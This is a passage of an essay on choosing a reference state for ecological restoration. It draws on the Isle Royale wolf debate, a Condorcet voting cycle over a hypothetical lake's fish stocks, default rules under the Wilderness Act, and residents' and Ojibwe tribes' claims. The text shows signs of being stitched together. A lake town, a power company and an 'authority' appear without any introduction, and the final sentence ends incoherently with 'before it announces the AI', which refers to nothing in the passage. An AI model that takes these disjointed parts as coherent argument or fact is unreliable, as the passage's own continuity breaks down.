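One way to choose between conflicting references is to hold a vote. Isle Royale never had one, but Vucetich and Peterson reported that 86% of the public comments up to then favoured having wolves there even if it took human intervention. The later plan drew nearly 5,000 comments, according to *Isle Royale likely to get 20-30 wolves over a 3-year span* (2018). The commenters weren't a random sample, and many of them liked wolves in particular. All four official plans were about wolves and none offered to bring back caribou and lynx, so the public was never asked to choose between the two historical communities.

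Even a fair vote may have no clear winner. Suppose three equally large groups rank the possible fish stocks like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want no management, or else a full restoration | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Anglers who want the lake they know and fear fishing bans | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| People who want the old lake back | 80 | 50 | 30 |

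Two of the three groups prefer 30 to 80, two prefer 80 to 50, and two prefer 50 to 30. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century. If the town votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. So an official who knows the rankings can get any of the three results by choosing which option to hold back.

Another approach is a default that is hard to change, such as a law against intervening. It protects a place from passing enthusiasm and from owners who keep asking until they get permission. Kevin Proescholdt of Wilderness Watch made this argument to the Sierra Club, saying that officials can't ignore a statute just because wolves are popular. But the Wilderness Act mentions both natural conditions and freedom from control, so officials could cite it to justify either intervening or not intervening. *Intended and unintended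 consequences of wolf restoration to Yellowstone and Isle Royale* concludes that intervening doesn't contradict the Act. A firm default needs wording that settles such conflicts in advance.

A default also stays in force while people deliberate, so a delay can determine the outcome. While the Park Service deliberated, the wolves fell from eight to two. A rule that requires two votes several years apart would guard against hasty changes, but a species could disappear between the votes.

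People who live in a place have a strong claim to choose the reference, because they know the place well and suffer the consequences of mistakes. The Māori communities that want some of their islands' old forests back have such a claim. Isle Royale has no permanent residents, but Indigenous people hunted, fished and mined copper there long before it was a park. The Park Service met with several Ojibwe tribes and discussed Anishinaabe teachings with one of them, the Fond du Lac Band. The tribes could advise, but a Park Service regional director approved the final plan.

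Local choice can be unfair to outsiders. The lake town might choose a high water level that leaves the next valley dry, so people downstream should have a say over effects that reach them. I think the authority should make non-intervention the default and let residents vote to change it after a public waiting period, with a faster procedure for emergencies. The power company would still have a reason to house hundreds of its workers on the shore before the vote, so the authority would need to decide who counts as a resident before it announces the AI.
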